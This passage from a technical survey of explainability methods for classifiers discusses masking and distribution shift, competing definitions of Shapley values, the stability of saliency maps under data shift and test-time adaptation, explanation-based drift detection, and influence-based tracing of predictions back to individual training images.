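Hooker and colleagues argue that when masking lowers accuracy, nobody can tell whether the cause is lost information or distribution shift. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, find this argument too weak. They point out that for one trained model the cause is clear, because changing the features changed the output, and a model trained on masked inputs would be a different model.

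Hase and colleagues call explanations that rely on unfamiliar masked inputs "socially misaligned" because they convey a different kind of information than people expect. People assume that an explanation reflects what the model learned from data about which features count for or against a decision. But the training data contains no direct evidence about the right output for an unfamiliar masked input, so this output depends heavily on the model's prior (the assumptions built into its design and training settings) and on the random seed.

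One example is a language model that learns to label single words as positive or negative. To explain a prediction, a researcher replaces the word with a marker that stands for a hidden word. Each word's importance is its score minus the marker's score. The marker never appeared in the labelled examples, so its score comes largely from the prior and the training settings, yet that score affects every explanation.

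The team then compared five ways of removing words from text:

- changing the model's attention settings so that it ignores the word
- replacing the word with the hidden-word marker
- deleting the word and closing the gap
- replacing the word's internal code with zeros
- averaging predictions over plausible substitutes from a language model

They trained two kinds of language model, with ten random seeds each, on two classification tasks, and removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the words at random. They took a smaller loss of accuracy as a sign that the altered text was more familiar to the model. The attention setting and the marker worked best, beating the third-best method by up to 5.5 percentage points. Zeros were up to 10.5 points worse than the marker, and plausible substitutes were regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method.

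That last result doesn't necessarily mean the substitutes were unfamiliar. Replacing "great" with "dull" in a film review produces an ordinary sentence with the opposite label, so accuracy can fall even when the text is natural. The comparison is more useful for choosing between the neutral fills.

Their remedy, Counterfactual Training, trains the model on masked text before its predictions are explained. Each training batch includes a second copy of every text that keeps only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its words, chosen at random, along with the original label. The model thus learns to estimate the label from the words that remain, which gives "missing" a definite meaning. Accuracy on masked text rose by up to 22.9 points, and the differences between fills almost disappeared. Accuracy on ordinary text fell by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets.

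Unlike ROAR, this approach explains the model that people will use, if its developers trained it this way from the start. Hase and colleagues don't claim that it removes all influence of the seed. They tested only text, but Jain and colleagues had a similar result with photographs. ResNet-50 changed its predictions much less under masking when they had trained it on images with half the patches removed.

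Explanations of models with Counterfactual Training often score worse on the usual measures. In a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, a random search could find a few words that left an ordinary model slightly more confident than the full text did. For models with Counterfactual Training, the best words found by the same search left the model about 15 points less confident than the full text did. Hase and colleagues attribute the ordinary model's better score to its erratic behaviour on unfamiliar text, which makes it easy to find fragments that push its confidence to an extreme.

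### The dispute over Shapley values

SHAP raises the question of the fill in a mathematical form. Let $v(S)$ be the output of a model with $n$ inputs when only those in the set $S$ are visible. The Shapley value of input $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\not\ni i}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

Researchers disagree about how to define $v(S)$. The two main candidates are

$$v_{\text{int}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\big],\qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(X)\,\big|\,X_S=x_S\big]$$

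where $\bar S$ is the set of hidden inputs. The interventional version, $v_{\text{int}}$, takes the hidden inputs from other examples at random. For a chest X-ray, this means pasting in regions from other patients, whether or not they fit. The conditional version, $v_{\text{cond}}$, uses only values that could occur together with the visible ones. The two versions agree if the inputs are independent, but the pixels of an image are not.

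Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use a model that depends on only one of its two inputs to argue for interventional Shapley values. Let $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1$, where both inputs are 0 or 1 with equal probability and always match. For an example with $x_1=x_2=1$, the output is ½ above its average. Interventional Shapley values give the whole ½ to $x_1$. Conditional values give ¼ to each input, because knowing $x_2$ reveals $x_1$. Janzing and colleagues argue that giving credit to $x_2$ is an error, because an algorithm's inputs cause its output and changing $x_2$ alone never changes this output.

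Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, argue for conditional Shapley values because interventional ones rely on a model's outputs for impossible inputs, which may be erratic. They built an artificial dataset in which 20 features normally agreed, and made outliers by reversing the first five. A detector found every outlier. Interventional values failed to rank those five features highest in a quarter of cases when the data had little noise, and in two-thirds when it had the most. Conditional values failed far less often.

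Frye and colleagues also trained a network to predict people's income, then adjusted the network to depend less on sex. The adjusted network made the same prediction as the original for 98.5% of people, yet the interventional value for sex fell to zero, while the conditional values stayed similar. One could argue that zero is correct, since the adjusted network gets the same information from other inputs. The disagreement is partly about whether "using sex" means taking it as an input or producing results that vary with it.

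Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) say in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice between interventional and conditional values depends on the purpose. They recommend interventional values for explaining a loan rejection, because the applicant wants to know about the bank's model. In their test, setting an applicant's top-ranked features to the average reduced the predicted risk more when the ranking was interventional. This is weak evidence, because in the linear model they used, the interventional value is by definition the effect of setting a feature to its average. A biologist looking for genes that influence a drug response cares about the data rather than one particular model. In a simulation with 40 relevant genes out of 1,000, the conditional ranking found more of the relevant genes.

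In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020), Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues call the choice between interventional and conditional values a catch-22. Interventional values are open to manipulation because a model can discriminate against real applicants but behave fairly on the artificial inputs that SHAP creates. Exact conditional values require a separate distribution for each set of visible inputs, or about 563 trillion distributions for an image with 49 regions. They also depend on which inputs the analyst includes. In Janzing and colleagues' example, leaving out $x_2$, which the model doesn't use, doubles the value of $x_1$ from ¼ to ½.

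The interventional version has a clear advantage under distribution shift because it can distinguish models that give the same outputs on the training data. Take again the models with weights $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0.5,0.5)$, trained on features that always agree and average zero. For a patient with features $(1,1)$, the interventional values equal each model's weights, so they differ between the models. The conditional values are $(0.5,0.5)$ for all three, which hides a difference that would matter at a hospital where the features disagree. In a deep network, though, pasting in regions from random patients creates many combinations that no hospital will ever produce, so a large interventional value may reflect behaviour that never matters.

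*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics, 2023) proposes a compromise that restricts the interventional calculation to realistic inputs. The interventional version is the default in recent releases of TreeSHAP, a widely used program for explaining models built from decision trees, according to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026). People may also find explanations clearer when the method ignores how features are related. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), the variant that analysts rated clearest draws every hidden feature independently, which makes impossible inputs even more common.

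## How saliency maps change when the test images change

Even unmasked images from a new hospital or scanner can be unfamiliar to a model, and their saliency maps may look different from the maps that developers saw before release. There are three possible reasons. The content may have changed. An opacity may be in the left lung instead of the right, for example, and a good map moves with it. The model may respond differently to the same content, because a new scanner renders it in a way that triggers other features or because someone has updated the weights. Or the saliency method may be unstable, so that the map changes even though the content and the model's behaviour have not.

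Saliency maps from two hospitals can differ for all of these reasons at once, so the informative experiments hold something fixed, usually the image or the model's output.

### A change of pixel encoding

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, isolated the unstable method by changing the input in a way that the model cancels exactly. They added a constant image $m$ to every input. If a neuron in the first layer computes $w^\top x+b$, lowering its bias by $w^\top m$ gives

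$$w^\top(x+m)+(b-w^\top m)=w^\top x+b$$

Every later layer then receives the same numbers as before, so the old and new networks have the same outputs and the same gradients. Kindermans and colleagues argue that a saliency method should be as insensitive to such a change as the model is, and they call this requirement input invariance.

"The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods" compares two networks that classify handwritten digits. One received pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other from −1 to 0, and both were 98.3% accurate. The input gradient and Guided Backprop produced identical maps for the two networks. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros produced different maps, as did gradient times input, which multiplies each derivative by the pixel's value.

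Suppose that in the site-marker example, new software adds 2 to every marker reading, and a developer compensates by changing the score from $x_1+4x_2$ to $x_1+4x_2-8$. A patient with features $(1,1)$ now has $(1,3)$, but the score is still 5 and the gradient is still $(1,4)$. Integrated gradients with a baseline of $(0,0)$, however, changes from $(1,4)$ to $(1,12)$, which makes the marker look three times as important.

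The scores changed because the baseline kept the same values when the encoding changed, so it no longer represented the same image. An image of zeros, for example, is black in one digit encoding and white in the other. If the developer moves the baseline to $(0,2)$ along with the data, the scores return to $(1,4)$. Kindermans and colleagues likewise found that integrated gradients passed when they defined the baseline as a uniform image of the lowest pixel value in the dataset, which moves with the encoding. That baseline failed when the constant added to the images was a checkerboard, because a uniform image cannot match that shift, and the checkerboard appeared in the maps. The experiment is therefore a better argument against careless baselines than against integrated gradients. It also differs from an ordinary change of scanner, where nobody adjusts the network to cancel the new brightness.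 The network's outputs may then change too, and a different map may accurately reflect that change.

Most classifiers turn class scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which depends only on the differences between scores. Adding the same quantity to every score therefore does not change the probabilities, but it can change the gradient of each score. *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy* (2026) shows that, as a result, HiResCAM, a relative of Grad-CAM, can give different maps for identical predictions. The paper proposes ContrastiveCAM as a remedy, which uses contrasts between classes so that anything common to all the scores cancels out.

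### Stability relative to the model

Researchers originally measured stability by dividing the change in a map by the change in the input. Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, object that a network may reach the same label for two nearly identical inputs by different internal routes, in which case the maps ought to differ. They propose the measure

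$$\max_{x'}\frac{\big\lVert (M(x)-M(x'))/M(x)\big\rVert}{\max(\Delta,\epsilon)}$$

where $x'$ ranges over slightly altered copies of $x$ with the same predicted label, and $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. $\Delta$ can be the change in the input, in the network's internal representation or in its output scores. High values mean instability. A map that changes a lot while the internal representation hardly moves points to the method, and one that changes in step with the representation points to the model.

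Agarwal and colleagues compared methods on three tables of personal data, covering credit, bail and income. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of noisy copies of an input, was the most stable relative to the representation and the output. Its advantage over the others averaged 12.7%, but no method was completely stable. However, a method that produced the same map for every input would get a perfect stability score of zero, so stability is worth having only in a method that also passes something like the randomization tests.

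The choice of $\Delta$ can change whether a training method appears to make saliency maps more or less stable. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) examined adversarial training, in which a network learns from images altered to make it fail. The resulting maps were sparser and more stable under random noise, but could be less stable relative to the output, possibly because adversarial training also stabilizes the output, which shrinks the denominator. Smoothing the network's internal feature maps improved stability on both measures.

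An explanation can also become inaccurate when the data change but the model and the explanation do not. *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations* (Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani, 2020) considers a model that predicts 1 whenever $x_2\ge 0$ but is explained as predicting 1 whenever $x_1\ge 0$. If the two features always agree, the explanation matches every prediction. If they become independent, and each is positive half the time, it matches only half of them. The paper proposes fitting explanations to the worst case among a set of possible shifts. Recomputing a saliency map for each new image avoids this problem, but a general claim based on maps from one hospital, such as "the model relies on the lungs", can still become wrong when the images change.

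### Maps of unfamiliar photographs

Gupta, Prasad and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Subset Selection for Robust Visual Explainability under Distribution Shifts*, measured how reliable explanations are on out-of-distribution photographs. They studied subset-selection methods, which divide an image into regions and build a subset by repeatedly adding the region that most improves an objective. The order of selection ranks the regions by importance.

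The in-distribution set was CUB, a collection of bird photographs. The comparison sets were NABirds, a different bird collection; 50 non-animal classes from CIFAR-100, which contains small pictures of everyday things; and CUB photographs altered with noise and geometric changes. Two scores measured faithfulness by averaging the probability of the predicted class. The insertion score takes this average as regions are added in ranked order, so higher is better, while the deletion score takes it as they are removed in that order, so lower is better.

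Gupta and colleagues compared an existing method, SMDL, with their own version of it. Their version adds random noise to the network's weights, with more noise for images far from the training data. It then avoids regions where the network's gradients look unlike those seen in training. The scores below all use the same method of dividing images into regions.

| Test set | Insertion, SMDL | Insertion, new method | Deletion, SMDL | Deletion, new method |
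|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.027 | 0.027 |
| NABirds | 0.523 | 0.556 | 0.017 | 0.016 |
| CIFAR-100 objects | 0.311 | 0.349 | 0.026 | 0.026 |
| Altered CUB | 0.368 | 0.380 | 0.018 | 0.017 |

SMDL's insertion score fell by 28% on NABirds, 57% on the CIFAR-100 objects and 49% on the altered photographs. Gupta and colleagues conclude that explanations degrade severely under shift. But the deletion scores improved slightly, which would be odd if the rankings had become much worse. Lower confidence would account for both results. If a network gives its answer a probability of 0.9 on familiar photographs and 0.5 on unfamiliar ones, a ranking that puts the key region first will score roughly 0.9 and 0.5 on insertion. The lower starting probability also tends to improve the deletion score. Dividing each score by the probability for the whole image would help to separate the effect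 of lower confidence from that of worse rankings. Both scores also rely on partly hidden images, so they share the problems that masking causes.

The new method raised the insertion score on every test set but did little to narrow the gaps between them. The gap between CUB and NABirds shrank from 0.202 to 0.182, and the one between CUB and its altered copies stayed at 0.357. In a second experiment, with the object detector GroundingDINO, the new method doubled the insertion score on altered photographs from 0.044 to 0.088, compared with 0.373 on the originals. The new method's deletion scores were worse than the existing method's in most settings.

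NABirds and CUB contain different birds, so these comparisons also mix a change in content with a change in the model's response. Using the same image twice removes the change in content.

### Models that adapt during use

Test-time adaptation updates a model during use, with the unlabelled images it receives. It is attractive in pathology, where stains and scanners vary between hospitals and expert labels are expensive. *Explanation Stability of Test-Time Adaptation in Computational Pathology* (Bahumanya, Harshith and colleagues, 2026) compared saliency maps for the same tissue images before and after adaptation, so any difference came from the model. The study tested seventeen options, including no adaptation, on five network architectures, in 2,958 runs.

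They compared maps with an index that averages six measures of agreement:

$$\mathrm{ESI}=\tfrac16\big(\mathrm{SSIM}+\cos+\rho'+\mathrm{IoU}+(1-\mathrm{KL})+(1-\mathrm{EMD})\big)$$

Here $\cos$ is cosine similarity, $\rho'$ is the rank correlation rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and IoU is the overlap of the top fifth of pixels. KL and EMD, also scaled from 0 to 1, measure how far importance has moved across the image. An unchanged map scores 1, but unrelated maps still score well above 0 because a rank correlation of zero becomes a $\rho'$ of 0.5. An index of 0.9 therefore indicates less similarity than it would if unrelated maps scored 0.

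CoTTA, one of the methods that changed maps most consistently, keeps training a network to match a slowly moving average of its earlier versions. Its index was 0.907 on Camelyon17, a set of lymph-node images from five hospitals, and 0.868 on NCT-CRC-HE, which has nine types of colorectal tissue. Bahumanya and colleagues attribute the lower figure to the harder task, but the datasets also differ in their source models and in the kind of shift. Both figures are averages over architectures with very different results. Pooled over the two datasets, CoTTA's index was 0.776 for EfficientNet-B3, a convolutional network, and at least 0.98 for the transformers, in which adaptation could change only a small part of the network.

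The most harmful methods included some of the least disruptive. T3A, which recomputes the template for each class at the last step of the network, and LAME, which adjusts predictions so that similar images get similar labels, both had an index of 1.000. T3A lowered the AUC by 0.134 and raised the calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, by 0.199. LAME left the AUC unchanged and raised the calibration error by 0.027. Bahumanya and colleagues counted 54 runs in which the AUC stayed within 0.02 of its old value while the calibration error rose by more than 0.05, and 51 of them involved LAME or T3A.

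This result arises largely because these methods do not change the main part of the network, which produces the maps. It also suggests that the maps no longer described the predictions users would receive. Integrated gradients has the completeness property, so a map of T3A's new predictions would normally have had to change.

### Rankings that depend on the method

Comparing a model's saliency maps of the same image before and after an update still doesn't give the model a single stability score. Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, trained three networks to sort chest X-rays into five classes. They kept the test images the same and compared each network's maps at epoch 8, when only its newly added layers had been trained, with those at epoch 19, after the rest had been fine-tuned. To exclude cases where fine-tuning corrected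 an error, they used only the 2,430 test images that all three networks classified correctly at both epochs.

The maps came from two variants of Grad-CAM. LayerCAM weights each grid cell by its own gradient, and Grad-CAM++ weights whole feature grids using higher-order gradients. The similarity between maps was measured by the overlap of the regions above a cut-off of 0.2 and by the correlation between the full maps.

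| Network | IoU, LayerCAM | IoU, Grad-CAM++ | Correlation, LayerCAM | Correlation, Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 | 0.220 | 0.386 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 | 0.368 | 0.345 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 | 0.403 | 0.506 |

InceptionV3 is the most stable network when measured with LayerCAM, but DenseNet201 is the most stable with Grad-CAM++, although all three networks had an AUC above 0.99 after fine-tuning. Elangovan and Ting conclude that anyone who makes a claim about stability should name the saliency method, and they recommend that regulators require developers to do so.

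In their figures, the correlations for both saliency methods rank the networks in exactly the opposite order to IoU, moving ResNet50V2 from last place to first. A low cut-off may partly explain this, because it gives widely spread maps a higher IoU. Two regions that each cover 80% of an image must have an IoU of at least 0.6, however different the patterns inside them. A claim about stability therefore also needs to name the measure used.

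### Changes in explanations as an alarm

A hospital without verified labels for new images can still monitor the inputs, but inputs change for many harmless reasons. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) describes a model at Clalit Health Services, an Israeli health provider, that uses 48 features to predict which patients will need hospital admission. In mid-2023 the monitoring system flagged a change in one blood test, and an investigation traced it to a new testing kit. The blood test had limited importance in the model, so an alarm weighted by feature importance might not have gone off, and it would have responded more strongly to a change in an important feature.

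*Explanation Shift* (Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues, 2023; revised 2025) presents a detector that computes Shapley values for held-out examples from the original source and for the new examples, then trains a second classifier to tell the two groups of explanations apart. An AUC well above 0.5 signals a shift, and the second classifier's coefficients indicate which features are responsible.

In one artificial test, the target was the product of two features, and the shift raised the correlation between them from 0 to 0.2. Comparing each feature separately showed no significant difference (p = 0.33 and 0.60), but the distributions of both features' Shapley values differed significantly (p < $10^{-140}$). A joint test of the inputs can also find this shift, but it would respond to a change in a feature that the model didn't use, which the detector did not flag. Mougan and colleagues also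 trained a model on Californian census data from 2014 to predict which people had long commutes. On 2018 data, the detector found the smallest change in California and the largest in Puerto Rico, where citizenship status contributed most to the change.

Because Shapley values sum to the prediction minus the average prediction, different predictions always imply different explanations, but explanations can also change when predictions don't. Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2025) give the example $f(x)=x_1+x_2$, where $x_1$ is uniform between 0 and 1 and $x_2$ between 1 and 2. Swapping the two ranges changes the explanations for both features but not the distribution of predictions. They present this sensitivity as an advantage. But the true relation in the example is also $x_1+x_2$, so the model is as accurate as before and the change in explanations is a false alarm.

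The site-marker example shows that an alarm can be only loosely related to accuracy. For the score $x_1+4x_2$, the interventional Shapley values are $x_1$ and $4x_2$. The table gives the AUC of a linear detector, the type used in the 2023 experiments, for distinguishing these values at the training hospital from those at a new one.

| Change at the new hospital | Model's accuracy | Detector's AUC |
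|---|---|---|
| None | 98.7% | 0.50 |
| Marker uninformative | 67.3% | 0.50 |
| Marker reversed | 9.0% | 0.50 |
| Disease in 5% of patients instead of 50% | 98.7% | 0.72 |

The linear detector misses both harmful shifts because they leave the average of each Shapley value at zero. It does detect the change in prevalence, which does not affect accuracy but would make the model's predicted probabilities too high. When the marker reverses, the two Shapley values usually have opposite signs, and a more flexible detector that could use this would reach an AUC of about 0.9.

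However, no detector of this kind could show how serious the problem was. Suppose that the marker keeps its meaning and the disease feature reverses instead. With half the patients ill, the unlabelled data and the maps have the same distributions as when the marker reverses, but the model's accuracy is 91.0% in one case and 9.0% in the other. Mougan and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect concept shift or predict a loss of accuracy. Mougan Navarro's thesis, *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025), therefore separates monitoring before predictions reach users from later monitoring, when the true outcomes may be known and accuracy can be measured.

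The evidence for this detector comes from tabular data, and its use on images was still an open question in the 2023 version. An age column means the same thing in every record, whereas the same pixel may show heart in one X-ray and lung in the next, so a detector trained on raw maps could react to how patients were positioned. For models that adapt during use, Bahumanya and colleagues suggest a narrower alarm that tracks how far the adapted model's maps drift from those of a frozen copy of the original model on the same images. This removes the positioning problem, but in their own benchmark such an alarm would not have gone off in at least 51 of the 54 runs where calibration failed unnoticed.

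## Tracing a prediction back to individual training images

A saliency map of a test image can mark only what that image contains, which is a serious limitation when a model makes a mistake because something is missing. Suppose a classifier learned from X-rays in which most sick patients had a metal token in the corner. Its score is $f(x)=x_1+4x_2-2$, where $x_1$ measures an opacity and $x_2$ is 1 if the token is present and 0 if it isn't. A sick patient from another hospital has $x_1=1$ and no token, so the score is −1 and the classifier predicts "healthy". With a token, the score would have been 3. Integrated gradients with a baseline of $(0,0)$ gives this patient the map $(1,0)$, which marks only the opacity, although the missing token caused the error. Occlusion also marks only the opacity if it covers regions with a fill that looks like empty background.

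The input gradient is a partial exception. Here it is $(1,4)$, so it would mark the corner, but a viewer would see only a bright spot on empty background and could easily dismiss it as noise. The token appears only in the training images.

### Three ways to retrieve training images

Training-data attribution scores each training example by its effect on a given prediction. The simplest substitute is a nearest-neighbour search. A developer runs every training image through the network, stores the features from the last hidden layer, and lists the training images whose features are closest to those of the test image. This measures which images the network represents as similar. It can also help identify which property of a region the network used, which a saliency map leaves open. If the network that sorted stars from moons relied on position, a star moved to the top left would probably have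 moons as its nearest neighbours, but if it relied on shape, they would be stars.

Searching for the training images whose features are most similar to a test image's takes few computing resources. ResNet-50 has 2,048 features in its last hidden layer, so the features of 1.2 million ImageNet photographs take up about 10 gigabytes. But a training image can have similar features to a test image even if removing it from the training set would not change the prediction for the test image.

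Influence functions estimate that effect. They come from robust statistics, and Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted them to modern machine learning. Let $L(z,\theta)$ be the loss, or error, of a model with weights $\theta$ on the labelled example $z$. The influence of a training example $z$ on a test example is

$$\mathcal I(z,z_{\text{test}})=-\nabla_\theta L(z_{\text{test}},\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z,\theta)$$

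A positive value means that giving $z$ more weight in training would raise the test loss, so $z$ is harmful to this prediction. With $n$ training examples, removing $z$ should change the test loss by about $-\mathcal I/n$.

$H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. It measures how strongly the rest of the training data resist a change in the weights. If the curvature is 100 in one direction and 5 in another, the same push moves the weights twenty times as far in the second direction. Unusual examples can therefore have a large influence, because few other examples constrain the weights in the same directions. Koh and Liang showed that without this term, in a model that distinguishes handwritten 1s from 7s, every training 7 appears to help with a test 7, although many of them are harmful.

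The Hessian also accounts for most of the computation. For the 25.5 million weights of ResNet-50, it would have about 650 trillion entries. Koh and Liang avoid building it by approximating the product $H^{-1}\nabla_\theta L(z_{\text{test}},\theta)$ directly and reusing this product for every training example.

Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression on 127 features of 20,000 diabetic patients to predict which ones would return to hospital. Only 3 of the 24 children in the data had returned, but Koh and Liang deleted 20 of the children who had not, leaving 4 children, 3 of whom had returned. The model then misclassified many children in the test set. Its coefficients, which are the gradient map of a linear model, did not reveal the fault, because 14 features had larger coefficients than the one for being a child. But for a randomly chosen child that the model got wrong, the four training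 children were each 30 to 40 times as influential as the next examples. This is good evidence that influence can expose a distribution shift that a gradient map misses, although the model was a simple one that suits the theory and Koh and Liang had introduced the fault themselves.

Gradient cosine similarity leaves out the Hessian. One small training step on $z$ moves the weights in the direction $-\nabla_\theta L(z,\theta)$, which lowers the test loss if the two loss gradients point the same way. The score is the cosine of the angle between them:

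$$S(z,z_{\text{test}})=\frac{\nabla_\theta L(z_{\text{test}},\theta)^\top\,\nabla_\theta L(z,\theta)}{\lVert\nabla_\theta L(z_{\text{test}},\theta)\rVert\,\lVert\nabla_\theta L(z,\theta)\rVert}$$

Training images with scores near 1 are helpful, while those with negative scores are harmful. Computing the scores takes a forward and a backward pass for each training image. Storing the full gradients for ImageNet would take about 120 terabytes, so developers have to recompute or compress them.

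Dividing by the gradient lengths stops outliers from dominating the list. In logistic regression, the gradient is proportional to the probability that the model gives to the label that was not recorded for the image. Without the division, a mislabelled image for which this probability is 99% would count 99 times as much as a well-fitted image for which it is 1%, other things being equal. *The Susceptibility of Example-Based Explainability Methods to Class Outliers* (2024) reports that existing methods tend to retrieve such high-loss examples for many predictions. However, an outlier may have had a large effect on the model, and the paper also reports that suppressing outliers can make the explanations less faithful.

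Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020) compared many retrieval methods in *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*. They checked whether the top-ranked training image belonged to the class the model had predicted. They also merged the original classes at random into two large ones, trained models on those, and checked whether the top-ranked image came from the same original class as the test image. The table gives average success rates.

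| Retrieval method | Same class | Same original class after merging |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between raw pixels | 0.615 | 0.644 |
| Distance between last-layer features | 0.880 | 0.631 |
| Influence functions | 0.372 | 0.309 |
| Gradient product, not divided by length | 0.701 | 0.403 |
| Gradient cosine | 0.996 | 0.753 |

Every method in the table passed a version of the randomization test except raw pixel distance, which ignores the model. The success rates measure plausibility, not faithfulness. Koh and Liang found that some of the training images that most helped a network recognise a fish were of dogs, which would count as a failure here even if the estimate was right. The same-class test also favours gradient cosine, because the gradient depends directly on the label, so examples with the same label tend to have similar gradients.

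### How reliable influence estimates are

The influence formula assumes that training has reached the single lowest point of a bowl-shaped loss, but deep networks have no such point. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, compared influence estimates with the actual effect of removing a training image and continuing to train. On handwritten digits, the rank correlation was 0.87 for a network with 2,600 weights but 0.22 for ResNet-50. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the correlation for ResNet-50 was 0.36 for the test image with the highest loss and 0.09 for one with a median loss.

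Training settings also affected the correlation, though not consistently. Without weight decay (a penalty on large weights), it fell from 0.51 to 0.12 for LeNet, a small network, on the digits, but rose from 0.63 to 0.73 for the deeper VGG13 on CIFAR-10. Each figure comes from one test image and 40 training images, so they show that accuracy varies widely but are weaker evidence of why.

On ImageNet the correlations were below 0.15, but retraining was itself an unreliable measure there. When Basu and colleagues trained their network for two more epochs without removing any images, the loss on one test image fell by 0.679, which could easily hide the effect of removing one photograph out of 1.2 million.

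Some of the apparent fragility therefore comes from noise in the check. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, examined the standard version, in which researchers retrain a model on many random subsets of the data and correlate the outputs with the predicted ones. If $\rho$ is the correlation without retraining noise, the correlation they would observe with $R$ random seeds per subset is

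$$\rho_R=\frac{\rho}{\sqrt{1+\nu/R}}$$

where $\nu$ is the variance caused by the seed divided by the variance caused by the choice of subset. For a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, the median $\nu$ was 3.43. Even a perfect method would then reach a correlation of only 0.48 with one seed and 0.77 with five. For two language models the ratio was much lower, at 0.19 and 0.39.

The retrieval scores also vary with the seed. In *f-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on handwritten digits twice, changing only the order of the first two images of a 1. One of these images had a high influence when it came first and a much lower one when it came second. They found low consistency between runs for influence functions and for two newer gradient-based methods, TracIn and TRAK.

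Averaging over many training runs improves predictions of how removing a training example will affect a model. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025), the correlation between predicted and actual effects of removing single examples approached 90% for a small network, once the averages covered hundreds of seeds. However, the number of runs needed to check such predictions grows quickly. In *LoRIF* (2026), checking 50 training examples for a small language model with 50 seeds took 2,550 training runs. An average over seeds also describes the training procedure, whereas a hospital uses one particular network, whose errors may depend on its random initialization.

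A change in the test image can alter the ranking of training images even when the model stays the same. The influence formula depends on the test image only through the gradient at that image, and *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (2017) argues that small changes to the image can change this gradient more as the number of pixels grows. The problem is therefore likely to be worse for X-rays than for the small pictures in most of these experiments.

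### Maps of the training images

A retrieved training image raises the same question as the test image, since it may contain an animal, a background and a marker, any of which could have mattered. Training feature attribution, which Bacha and George (2025) introduced for image models in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, computes a saliency map of the training image instead of the test image. The map explains the retrieval score and not the class score. With gradient cosine as that score, it is

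$$M_{\text{train}}=\nabla_{x_{\text{train}}}S(z_{\text{train}},z_{\text{test}})$$

A pixel gets a large value in the map if a small change to it would make the training image more or less helpful for this prediction. Bacha and George use SmoothGrad to make the maps less noisy. The same training image can have different maps for different predictions. In a training photograph of a person with a dog, the map marks the person when the test image shows a person, and the dog when the test image shows a dog.

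They illustrate the idea with ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty $\lambda$ on large weights. The true rule is $y=x_1+x_2$, but all the training points lie on the first axis except one, $(0,c)$, which has the label $c$. The second weight is then $c^2/(c^2+\lambda)$, and the prediction for a test point $(0,t)$ is

$$\frac{t\,c^2}{c^2+\lambda}$$

With $c=2$, $\lambda=1$ and $t=3$, the prediction is $3\times4/5=2.4$, which is below the true value of 3 because of the penalty. A ridge regression prediction is an exact sum of contributions from the training points, each equal to the point's label times a coefficient. The coefficient splits into one part for each coordinate. The point $(0,2)$ has coefficient $3\times2/5=1.2$ and label 2, so it contributes $1.2\times2=2.4$, the whole prediction. The first coordinate contributes nothing, and neither do the other training points,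 because their second coordinate is zero.

A saliency map of the test point would also mark the second coordinate, but it wouldn't show that the prediction depends on a single label. If someone had recorded that label as −2 by mistake, the prediction would be −2.4, but the map would still mark the same coordinate.

Bacha and George use a different formula for networks from the exact decomposition in this example. Their practical method would return an empty map here, because the loss gradients of $(0,2)$ and $(0,3)$ point in the same direction. The cosine between them is already at its maximum of 1, so its gradient with respect to the training point is zero. The example explains the aim well but doesn't validate the method.

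In the more persuasive demonstration, Bacha and George added a red square to the bottom right corner of the training photographs of sheep, left the test photographs unaltered, and fine-tuned a ResNet-18 to tell sheep from cows. The network learned to rely on the square and often misclassified test sheep as cows. For one of these errors, a Grad-CAM map mainly highlighted the sheep, which looked reassuring but didn't reveal the cause. The training images that most influenced the prediction were sheep with red squares, and their maps highlighted the square more than the animal.

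The maps were essential to this result because the training images of sheep contained the square, so any method that retrieved sheep would have retrieved squares, whatever features the network used. Bacha and George also knew what to look for, so their experiment doesn't show that a person who hadn't planted the square would notice it. Other researchers have examined that question with a blinded test of influence rankings.

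In a follow-up on CIFAR-10, the researchers added a patch to between 0% and 100% of the training dogs and tested the network on ships with the same patch. As the patch became more common, the network misclassified more of the ships, and a growing share of the most important pixels in the harmful training images fell inside the patch. This result supports the method, but the experiment used only five test ships at each level. The patch was also visible in the test images, where an ordinary saliency map might have found it, so the experiment doesn't test the case of a missing cue.

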